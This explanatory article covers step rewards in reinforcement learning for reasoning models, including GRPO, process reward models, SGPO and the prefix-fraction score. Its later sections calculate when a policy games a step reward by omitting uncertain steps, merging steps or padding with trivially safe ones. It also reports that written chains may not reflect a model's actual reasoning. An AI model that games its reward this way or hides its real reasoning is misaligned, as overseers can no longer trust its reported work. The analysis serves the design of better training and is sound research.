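# Step rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and why policies learn to skip uncertain steps

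## How reasoning models are rewarded for their steps

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate working before they give an answer. Developers improve them largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. A step reward also scores the working, usually by how much of it a checker finds correct. Advocates argue that step rewards can let a model learn something even when all its answers are wrong, and that they help with safety by favouring reasoning people can follow and approve. A model can raise its step reward by reasoning better, but also by leaving out steps it would probably get wrong, running several steps together, or adding correct steps that contribute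 nothing.

### Chains, policies and rollouts

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school problem as an example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A model might write: call the numerator x; the denominator is then 3x − 7; so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5; so 5x = 6x − 14; so x = 14. This written working is a chain, and each line is a step. The division into steps is a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for every step, and under this convention a model that changes its line breaks also changes its number of steps.

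A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the problem and everything written so far, and the software draws one. The model is called a policy when viewed as a rule for assigning probabilities to possible continuations. A rollout is one complete response, including both the chain and the answer, sampled from the policy during training.

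In reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples rollouts, assigns each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of better rollouts become more probable and those of worse ones less probable. The policy does not need a reference solution to copy. Nothing in this procedure is specific to reasoning, so whatever the high-scoring rollouts have in common becomes more frequent, whether that is sound argument or convenient omission.

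### How GRPO compares rollouts

To separate better from worse, the algorithm needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes that standard from the policy's other attempts at the same problem. It samples a group of rollouts and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

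A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. When the reward is for the whole rollout, every token in it receives the same advantage, so even the correct steps of a failed rollout become less probable. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalises drift from a reference model, but the direction of the update depends on how the rollout's reward compares with the others in its group.

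Suppose the policy produces four rollouts, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √3/4, about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Some implementations, including the one in *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, use the sample standard deviation instead, which is 0.5 here. This changes the advantages to about 1.5 and −0.5 but keeps their ratio the same.

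Now suppose that all four are wrong. Every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *ThinkPrior* avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, while *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training beyond the first correct answer, follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the group. Four correct rollouts also produce no update, but in that case the policy has little left to learn. The missing update matters more when all four are wrong, because this happens on the problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

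Groups often give no signal because their rollouts all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of four with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. On a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, four rollouts all fail 81% of the time, and eight all fail 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the general formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using published solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They found that, on average, 59% of groups of four and 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, counting both all-correct and all-wrong groups.

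How much the lost signal harms training is less certain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO at successive points in training and reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative test performance. A weaker policy produces more all-wrong groups however the algorithm handles them, so the correlation cannot show that the missing updates cause the weakness.

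One remedy is to discard unanimous groups and sample again. This took 3.5 times as many samples in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, which reduced each problem to a single success probability. Resampling also doesn't help on problems the policy never solves, and Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4% of the problems.

Step rewards can also help when every rollout in a group is wrong. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for this reason. It gives a wrong rollout partial credit that grows with its prefix fraction, the share of its steps that come before the first error. Suppose one of four wrong rollouts has five steps and first goes wrong at the third, while the other three go wrong at the first step. The last row below uses the plain fraction as the reward.

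| Group of four | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, three wrong | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, outcome reward | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, step reward | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.173 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The first and last rows have the same advantages. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the size of the partial credit cancels out, and a wrong answer with two good steps is reinforced as strongly as a right answer in the first group. A credit of 0.04 would have produced the same advantages. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the step score directs the update, so a small edge in that score can determine which chain the policy imitates, regardless of what produced the edge.

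This practical case for step rewards concerns an algorithm that works with small groups, and does not show that outcomes carry too little information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible chains. They suggest that the gap between the two seen in practice comes from limitations of the algorithms.

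### Process rewards and step verifiers

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each step has its own score, and the algorithm normalises these scores across all the steps in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Chen and colleagues instead combine the step judgments into a single number per rollout and leave the rest of GRPO unchanged.

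Researchers have used three kinds of verifier to judge steps. One is a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step of a chain. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues estimates, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes PRMs that predict whether a step is correct from those that predict whether it will lead to the right answer. A true statement that leads to a dead end would get a high score from the first kind and a low score from the second.

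A general language model can also serve as the judge without special training. Chen and colleagues gave a rollout and a reference solution to existing models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model DeepSeek-V3, and asked them to find the first clear mistake in the rollout. They then took a majority vote over several judgments.

When the chain is a formal proof, a proof checker can check the steps. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. Each step is a tactic, a command that replaces the statement still to be proved with simpler ones. Lean reports which tactics fail, and when computing the reward, Kim and Yun treat everything from the first failure onwards as failed. A tactic that Lean accepts is guaranteed to be locally sound, but it may contribute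 nothing to finishing the proof.

Every such reward is open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing better at what the designers wanted to measure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant, rewarded for user satisfaction, that could steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. With a PRM, the obvious danger is that the policy finds steps the PRM wrongly approves. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining step scores with answer checks, warns against using PRMs as the main reward. A sound proof checker removes false approvals, but the policy can still change which steps it submits for checking.

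### How process supervision arose

The idea of rewarding steps began as an argument about safety. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning, claimed that systems optimised for outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game whatever measures the outcome. It recommended dividing long tasks into short ones that people understand and supervising each on its merits.

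Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough experimental comparison, using school-level word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But among correctly answered problems, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's chains contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. One such chain, for a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, included the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12 for two days.

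Uesato and colleagues also trained a policy on step scores. At every step they sampled 96 candidates, kept the one their PRM rated highest, and continued from there. They then trained the policy on the resulting solutions. When the PRM also chose among the finished solutions, wrong answers fell to 12.9% and chains with errors to 3.8%. Most of the gain came from this final selection, since a policy trained only by imitation had already reached 14.1% and 3.5% with it. The error counts for chains are too noisy to show whether 3.5% is better than 3.8%. They observed that a policy which maximises the PRM's score typically minimises the chance of a mistake on the current step. Such a policy may therefore choose a safe step over the one the solution needs.

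In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed with harder problems, a model from the GPT-4 family and about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Their labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. For each test problem, the researchers sampled up to 1,860 finished solutions and used the PRM to select the best, scoring each solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities for its steps. The selected solutions were correct on 78.2% of the problems, well above the rate for solutions selected by a model trained on outcomes. The best scoring rule counted "neutral" steps, which were valid but made no progress, as good.

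Lightman and colleagues used these step scores to select among solutions and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the policy that wrote them. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurred this distinction by describing a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The distinction matters because a policy can adapt to the verifier only while it is being trained. Liu and colleagues find in their survey that PRMs often beat outcome-based reward models at selecting among solutions, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking.

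### The alignment argument of 2023

OpenAI presented process supervision as a contribution to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It argued that outcome rewards reinforce any process that ends in the right answer, including one that no human would approve of. The face-mask chain is a harmless example. Lightman and colleagues add that in the worst case a model could become misaligned by learning to exploit the outcome measure.

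According to this argument, process supervision gives feedback on every step, so it directly rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse. The model learns to follow a procedure people have approved, so they are more likely to understand its reasoning.

The remaining premises concern whether developers will adopt process supervision. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which is known as an alignment tax, and developers under pressure to release the most capable model may refuse to use them. In OpenAI's results, process supervision improved performance, so the tax was negative. Developers would then have a selfish reason to adopt it, which would benefit alignment.

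Experiments by Uesato and colleagues support the premise about outcome rewards. The evidence for the negative tax is narrower. OpenAI measured the tax by selecting among solutions to mathematics problems, and acknowledged that it was unknown how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics. OpenAI also did not determine whether the tax stays negative when a policy is trained to maximize the step scores.

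The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the written chain contains the steps on which the answer rests. Otherwise, humans could approve every line without approving the process that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a written chain does not necessarily represent the model's reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested part of this premise on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they used the model's internal state to measure how much probability it already gave the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and on only 4.4% for one model on a set of planning problems. In most of the mismatches, the internal signal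 had settled but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. The method shows when an answer forms, but not which written steps it depended on. Still, the results are good evidence that much of a chain can be unnecessary for reaching the answer.

The opposite case, in which the chain leaves out steps that the answer depends on, is more serious for step rewards. In the fraction problem, a model that goes straight from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to x = 14 has written nothing false, so a verifier that looks only for false steps doesn't penalize it.

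## Scoring a chain by the correct steps before its first error

When a verifier finds a false step, the reward designer has to decide what to do with the steps after it. Many designs score only the steps before the error.

### Why scoring stops at the first error

Suppose a model attempts the fraction problem but miscopies the ratio 2/5 as 1/2:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
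3. So x/(3x − 7) = 1/2.
4. So 2x = 3x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Only the third step contains a mistake. The fourth and fifth follow from it by correct algebra, but the numerator should be 14, so both are false for the fraction in the problem. A verifier would accept them if it checked only that each step follows from the one before, but would reject them if it checked each step against the problem.

For this reason Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call the correctness of steps after an error "ill-defined", and they label prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix counts as wrong if it contains an error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. The labels can change only once, from right to wrong, at the first error. Both verifiers above would put that error at step three.

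Developers can also measure how well a PRM finds the first wrong step, which is a practical reason to base the reward only on that step's position. The position has a clear right answer, which benchmarks such as ProcessBench use to test PRMs. A PRM's score for a given step is harder to judge because, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix*, steps rarely have a true score to compare it with.

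The rule has drawbacks. If the third step of a chain is wrong but the fourth doesn't depend on it, we can still tell whether the fourth is correct, but the score ignores it. Reasoning models also often notice a mistake and fix it a few lines later, and the rule gives no credit for the fix. Jia and colleagues exclude such chains from their main analysis and convert them to a simpler form before applying their method.

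The share of a wrong chain that is scored depends on where the first error falls. In 3,000 wrong rollouts that Liu and colleagues sampled during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct steps made up 34% of the chain on average across all the rollouts. Most wrong chains therefore contain something to reward, but about two thirds of the average wrong chain is left unscored.

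### Five ways to score the same chain

Let n be the number of steps in a chain and k the position of the first wrong one, with k = n + 1 if there is none. Five scores are in use or under discussion:

- **Prefix length** is k − 1, the number of steps before the first error. For the chain above it is 2.
- **Prefix fraction** is (k − 1)/n, here 2/5.
- **Share of correct steps** is the number of steps the verifier accepts, wherever they stand, divided by n. It is 4/5 if the verifier accepts the last two steps because they follow from the third, and 2/5 if it rejects them as false.
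- **All-steps-correct** is 1 if the chain has no wrong step and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.
- **Lowest step score** applies to verifiers that give each step a number between 0 and 1, and is the smallest of those numbers. If the verifier gives 0.9 to each correct step and 0.2 to the wrong one, it is 0.2.

Scoring a chain by its lowest step score follows what Jia and colleagues call the weakest-link principle, that a chain is correct only if every step is. With yes-or-no verdicts, this score is the same as the all-steps-correct score. The table compares the five scores on other chains, using the same values of 0.9 and 0.2 and a verifier that accepts steps that follow from an earlier error.

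| Chain | Prefix length | Prefix fraction | Share of correct steps | All steps correct | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, only the first wrong | 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps, only the third wrong | 2 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps, only the fifth wrong | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10 steps, only the fifth wrong | 4 | 2/5 | 9/10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps, none wrong | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

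If a five-step chain has one wrong step, its share of correct steps is the same whether the error comes first or last. All-steps-correct scoring gives every flawed chain a zero, so a group of flawed chains produces no update, which is the problem step rewards were supposed to fix. Prefix length and prefix fraction both rank flawed chains by how far they got before the first error. They differ on the ten-step chain because the fraction also depends on the total number of steps. The policy controls that total and can raise the fraction by leaving steps out.

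### Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization

Chen and colleagues proposed Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization (SGPO) for all-wrong groups. SGPO uses the prefix fraction, which they call the Reasoning Trajectory Score (RTS).

They give the judge a reference solution and instruct it to go through the rollout sentence by sentence, explain why each correct sentence is correct, and stop at the first clear mistake that leads away from the solution. This wording is looser than a strict first-error rule because a judge could skip an error that the model later corrected.

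The judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem, because it is given the reference solution. Chen and colleagues give the example of a competition problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs, which neither the policy nor DeepSeek-V3, one of their judges, solved in 16 attempts. They argue that SGPO therefore differs from distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's answers and inherits its failures. The argument holds for the judge, but the reference solutions still bring in knowledge that the policy lacks.

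Chen and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, to judge where the first error occurred in each rollout, and tested the effect of taking a majority vote over several judgments. With four judgments per rollout instead of one, the trained policy's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 64.64 to 65.23, and the standard deviation between training runs fell from 0.41 to 0.18.

The formal definition of the RTS uses a count of steps, but the judge may not have counted them. An earlier version of the paper, which called the method Spectral Policy Optimization, includes an example prompt in which the judge has to divide the character position of the first wrong sentence by the number of characters in the whole rollout. In the prompt's example, a mistake that starts at character 232 of 19,232 gives a score of 0.0121. This score doesn't change when the policy moves its line breaks,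 but it does change with sentence length. It also requires a language model to count thousands of characters. Chen and colleagues suggest having the judge copy out the wrong sentence instead, so that ordinary software can locate it.

### From score to reward

A rollout with the right answer gets a reward of 1 in SGPO, whatever its steps look like. A rollout with a wrong answer gets a reward between 0 and 1 from a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

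reward = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(RTS − γ)))

Here γ is the threshold, the score at which the reward reaches one half, and β controls how steeply the reward rises around it.

The published formula lacks the minus sign in front of β, although it requires both constants to be positive. As written, it would give a higher reward for an earlier error. This must be a mistake, because Chen and colleagues describe the reward as penalising early mistakes, and their theoretical example gives a higher reward for a longer correct prefix. Liu and colleagues restate the formula with the exponent β·RTS + γ and say that more correct steps receive a higher reward, which is true only if β is negative.

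The values of the constants are also unclear. The paper gives them as 10 and 0.5, in an order that makes 10 the threshold and 0.5 the steepness, but the RTS never exceeds 1, so no rollout could come near a threshold of 10. The reverse assignment fits the roles the paper describes. It also fits a remark in the earlier version that raw scores of 0.1 and 0.2 come out much alike after scaling. With a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, they become 0.02 and 0.05, while a score of 0.8 becomes 0.95. The project page, SpectralPO, offers the trained models, but the constants can't be determined from them.

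The table shows how each assignment affects three wrong rollouts with scores of 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The advantages are calculated as if these three rollouts were the whole group.

| RTS | Advantage from the plain RTS | Reward if β = 10, γ = 0.5 | Advantage | Reward if β = 0.5, γ = 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | −1.22 | 0.269 | −1.34 | 0.0082 | −1.20 |
| 3/5 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.28 | 0.0090 | −0.04 |
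| 4/5 | 1.22 | 0.953 | 1.06 | 0.0100 | 1.24 |

The rewards differ by a factor of 30 to 100, but most of the difference disappears when GRPO divides by their spread. With a threshold of 10, the sigmoid is so close to a straight line over the range of the RTS that the advantages nearly match those from the plain score. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle rollout gets a larger advantage because it lies above the threshold. The missing minus sign would matter much more than the order of the constants, because it would reverse the sign of every advantage in an all-wrong group and the policy would learn to make its mistakes sooner.

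Normalisation also limits how much the sigmoid can reduce the effect of noise. Chen and colleagues say the sigmoid makes training less sensitive to small errors by the judge because it squeezes low scores together. That works when the group also contains a much better rollout. But when every score in the group is low, GRPO's normalisation stretches the small differences out again, even if they come only from the judge's errors.

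In a group that also contains a correct answer, the constants would make a large difference. For example, a group might have one correct rollout, one wrong rollout with an RTS of 4/5, and two that go wrong at the first step. With a threshold of 0.5, the advantages are 1.05, 0.95, −1.00 and −1.00, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer almost as strongly as the right one. With a threshold of 10, they are 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.58, which is close to what a plain outcome reward would give. The experiments avoided this problem by applying the judge's scores only to groups with no correct answer.

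### A two-step model of learning

Chen and colleagues back the method with a theorem about a very small case. Every chain has exactly two steps, and the policy can take a good or a bad action at each. They leave out chains in which a good second step follows a bad first one, on the grounds that this should not happen, so three chains remain:

| Chain | Outcome reward | SGPO reward |
|---|---|---|
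| Good, then good | 1 | 1 |
| Good, then bad | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bad, then bad | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a correct first step and q the probability of a correct second step after a correct first one. Both start at 1/2. At each update the algorithm compares two rollouts, with no limit on how far the probabilities move. By the theorem, p and q approach 1 under both rewards, and after every update SGPO has a higher p and a higher probability of a fully correct chain, pq.

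SGPO's gain comes from learning the first step faster. In the first update, p and q both rise to 0.531 under the outcome reward, while under SGPO p rises to 0.562 and q to only 0.516. The probability of a correct chain is then 0.290 under SGPO, compared with 0.282 under the outcome reward. SGPO learns the first step faster because it can learn from two wrong rollouts when only one of them has a correct first step. It learns the second step more slowly because the update reinforces the whole of the better rollout, including its wrong second step.

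The theorem assumes a perfect judge, because the rewards in its model depend on the actions themselves. It also fixes the number of steps at two, so the policy cannot drop, merge or add any. The proof shows that partial credit can speed up learning, but it cannot show whether policies will skip steps to get it.

### What the training runs showed

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 problems set between 1997 and 2023 for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The policy produced eight rollouts per problem, or four for the largest model. Training usually ran for 12 epochs, or passes through the problems. Chen and colleagues used the judge only in the first three, reasoning that problems a model still could not solve after that were probably beyond it.

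The table shows average scores from the earlier version of the paper on nine mathematics benchmarks, which come from American and Chinese competitions and exams. The two "Distill" models had already been trained to imitate the long chains of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's o4-mini for the others.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | SGPO | Benchmarks on which SGPO beat, tied with or trailed GRPO |
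|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.85 | 63.72 | 65.41 | 8, 0, 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.58 | 53.06 | 53.81 | 6, 0, 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.85 | 40.11 | 41.00 | 6, 0, 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.74 | 44.39 | 45.06 | 5, 1, 3 |

SGPO had the higher average for all four models, by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and scored higher in 25 of the 36 comparisons. The largest gain was 7.3 points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on a Chinese competition, and the largest loss was 4.5 points, for the 14-billion-parameter model on Chinese graduate entrance questions. On the 2025 AIME, both Distill models scored lower after SGPO than before any training.

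These are the best results after tuning, and several of the benchmarks have only about 30 questions. When Chen and colleagues repeated the SGPO training of the Llama model several times, its mean score over the nine benchmarks was 53.27, just 0.2 points above the tuned GRPO result. This comparison favors GRPO, since it sets SGPO's mean against GRPO's best result, but it suggests that the true gain for this model is small.

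There is better evidence that SGPO helps on hard problems, where all-wrong groups occur. On five of the smaller benchmarks, which total 209 questions, the SGPO policy solved 180 within 16 attempts and the GRPO policy solved 171. Ten questions were solved only by the SGPO policy and one only by the GRPO policy.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two models only on groups in which every answer was wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 64.22 to 69.53 on one American competition and from 17.08 to 20.42 on the 2024 AIME, but fell from 83.60 to 83.00 on a broader set of problems. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the problems it had trained on, falling from 31.70 to 30.11, but improved on three of the four other benchmarks. So training a policy only on its own wrong answers can improve it, but not reliably.

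Weaker judges did about as well as strong ones. Whether the sigmoid helps is less clear. Chen and colleagues say that removing the two constants weakens performance, and in repeated runs with QwQ-32B as judge, the score on one competition fell from 90.08 to 88.83. But in their table of best results, the average is slightly higher without the constants (65.08 against 64.91).

### Does judging correctness prevent reward hacking?

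Chen and colleagues claim that SGPO mitigates reward hacking. They argue that PRMs usually estimate the chance that a prefix will lead to the right answer, or how much a step changes that chance. These estimates are speculative, and a policy can learn to write prefixes that only look promising. SGPO's judge instead assesses whether steps are correct, which is a more definite question, and it has access to the whole rollout and a reference solution.

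This is a reasonable argument against rewarding a predicted chance of success, but it does not distinguish SGPO from PRMs in general, since some PRMs, including the one from Lightman and colleagues, also judge correctness. The SGPO judge can also approve a false step, and even with a perfect judge, the policy could still choose which steps to write down.

The experiments do not test the claim. Chen and colleagues compared SGPO with GRPO and left comparisons with PRM rewards to future work. They mainly measured the accuracy of final answers, and the gains on unfamiliar benchmarks are evidence against severe hacking. But the policy had little opportunity to hack the judge's scores, which were used in only a quarter of the epochs, and then only for groups in which every answer was wrong. The outcome reward governed the rest of training. Longer exposure to the judge's scores could lead to more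 hacking.

They also measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell faster under SGPO than under GRPO, which they take as a sign of faster learning. But it would also fall faster if the policy were settling into a habit of skipping hard steps.

Responses during training averaged about 6,000 tokens for the Distill models and 1,000 for the others, the only length figures Chen and colleagues report. The Distill models more often reached the length limit partway through sound reasoning, and the researchers consider these unfinished chains especially useful to learn from. But the RTS gives any chain that stops before making a mistake a score of 1, the maximum. When every chain in a group is wrong, SGPO therefore favours an error-free chain that gives no answer over one that makes its first error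 four fifths of the way through.

They report neither the number of steps per chain nor how length changed over training, so their results cannot show whether policies raised the RTS by reasoning better or by leaving steps out. Tracking the length of the correct prefix and the total number of steps separately would help, because better reasoning lengthens the prefix, while omission reduces the total.

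## When leaving out an uncertain step raises the score

The following original calculation shows when a policy can raise its expected prefix fraction by leaving out steps, merging them or padding the chain. It uses a simple model of the verifier, so it can show which chains earn a higher expected reward, but not what policies learn to write.

### The expected score of a chain

Suppose that the verifier accepts step i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other steps. The probability that it accepts all of the first k steps is the prefix product Pₖ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. The expected number of steps before the first error is the sum of these products, because the chain gets at least k steps in with probability Pₖ. Dividing by the number of steps gives the expected prefix fraction:

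S = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ n

In the fraction problem, the third step introduces the ratio 2/5. Suppose the policy gets this step right in 60% of its rollouts and each of the other steps right in 95%.

| Step | Chance of acceptance | Prefix product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x | 0.95 | 0.9500 |
| 2. The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| 3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.5415 |
| 4. So 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 0.5144 |
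| 5. So x = 14 | 0.95 | 0.4887 |

The products add up to 3.397, so the expected score is 3.397 ÷ 5 = 0.679. The whole chain is correct 49% of the time.

### Omission

Now suppose that the policy goes straight from the denominator to 5x = 6x − 14. If the verifier ignores the gap and accepts the four remaining steps as often as before, the expected score rises to 0.881. The effect depends on which step is missing:

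| Step left out | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| First or second | 0.644 |
| Third | 0.881 |
| Fourth or fifth | 0.727 |

Leaving out a safe early step lowers the score, because the chain loses a line that the verifier would almost certainly have counted, but leaving out a late step raises the score even if the step is safe. The prefix products never increase along the chain, so removing the last one cannot lower their average. A chain that stopped after its first line would score 0.95, and only a separate reward for answers trains the policy to continue.

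In general, leaving out step j pays when

S + (1/pⱼ − 1) × T > Pⱼ

where T is the sum of the prefix products after step j. The second term on the left is the benefit of removing a risk from everything that follows, and it grows as the step becomes less certain. The step does not have to be very uncertain, however. With the other steps at 0.95, leaving out the third pays unless the policy gets it right more than 99.2% of the time.

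This assumes that the gap doesn't harm later steps. If the gap lowers the next step's acceptance probability to r, the expected score becomes (0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.9025r + 0.9025 × 0.95r) ÷ 4. This is above 0.679 as long as r is above about 0.49, so omission still roughly breaks even when the next step fails half the time.

Leaving out the step lowers the score even less if the error it causes comes later, and least if the error comes in the last line. Suppose the verifier accepts 5x = 6x − 14 as usual and the omission makes only the last line, which gives the answer, less likely to be right. The four-line chain then scores 0.677 even if that line is always wrong, and it beats the full chain if the line is right just 1% of the time.

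### Merging

Omitting a step raises the score only if the verifier overlooks the gap, but merging steps can raise it even if the verifier catches every false claim. If the policy writes the third and fourth steps as one line, the verifier accepts that line only when both parts are right, with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The chain's acceptance probabilities are then 0.95, 0.95, 0.57 and 0.95, and its expected score is 0.714.

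Merging step j into the next one removes Pⱼ from the average and leaves the other prefix products unchanged. The new score is (nS − Pⱼ) ÷ (n − 1), which is greater than the current score S exactly when Pⱼ is less than S. In the example, P₃ is 0.54 and S is 0.68, so merging the third step into the fourth raises the score. Merging the third step into the second would instead remove P₂, which is 0.90, and lower the score to 0.624.

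Under the same rule, merging the two safe steps at the end raises the score to 0.721. The best arrangement keeps the first two lines, which are safe, and combines everything from the uncertain step onwards into a third, for a score of 0.780. The mathematics is no better than before, and the chain is still fully correct 49% of the time.

### Padding

Adding a step that the verifier is certain to accept adds a term to the average. If the new step comes after step j, that term is the prefix product Pⱼ, so the step raises the score exactly when Pⱼ is greater than S. At the start of the chain the prefix product is 1, so adding one such step there, perhaps a restatement of the problem, raises the score to (1 + 3.397) ÷ 6 = 0.733. Adding it after the third step would lower the score. A policy therefore gains most from padding at the beginning, where it could also raise the score by splitting safe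 steps into smaller ones.

The padding has to be very safe, because an error in it would immediately end the scored part of the chain. Adding an opening step raises the score only if the verifier accepts it more than 92.7% of the time. Padding also raises the score slowly, so the policy would need to add nine certain steps at the start to score higher than it does by omitting the third step. But padding helps even if later steps fail, and enough of it brings the score as close to 1 as the length limit allows.

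*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. Its reward subtracts 0.3 when the judge flags a loop and the final answer is not exactly right. In the example, this penalty would outweigh the gain from up to 72 opening steps that are certain to be correct, but only if the judge flagged them as padding.

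*Cliff* (2026) gives a formal condition for removing the incentive to pad from a reward that credits each token before the first error. The credit per token in a wrong rollout is λA − b, where A is the advantage of a correct rollout, λ is the share of A that the method passes on, and b is a baseline that it subtracts. If λA is no greater than b, a wrong rollout cannot gain by lengthening its valid part. Since b is about 0.05, λ has to be very small, and the main experiments set it to zero. But the condition also removes the reward for getting further by real reasoning. *Cliff* concludes that changing the shape of the reward cannot separate padding from progress, so the judge has to do it.

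*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) report that policies under related rewards have both added steps and collapsed their chains into one step during training.

The incentives depend on which score is used. The next table applies four of the scores defined earlier to the same example, with the same acceptance probabilities.

| Chain | Prefix fraction | Prefix length | Share of correct steps | All steps correct |
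|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 0.679 | 3.40 | 0.880 | 0.489 |
| Third step omitted, gap unnoticed | 0.881 | 3.52 | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| Third and fourth merged | 0.714 | 2.86 | 0.855 | 0.489 |
| One certain step added at the start | 0.733 | 4.40 | 0.900 | 0.489 |

Merging steps raises only the prefix fraction. Neither merging steps nor adding steps that are certain to be correct changes the all-steps-correct score, because neither changes the probability that the whole chain is right. Leaving out an uncertain step raises all four scores if the omission goes unnoticed.

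### The best-scoring wrong answer

SGPO gives the step score only to rollouts with wrong answers. A verifier given the right answer will reject at least the line that states a wrong one, so a finished chain of n steps can have at most n − 1 steps before its first error. The highest-scoring wrong rollout therefore consists of n − 1 safe steps followed by a jump to the answer, with a prefix fraction of (n − 1)/n. This is 0.8 for a chain of five steps and 0.95 for twenty.

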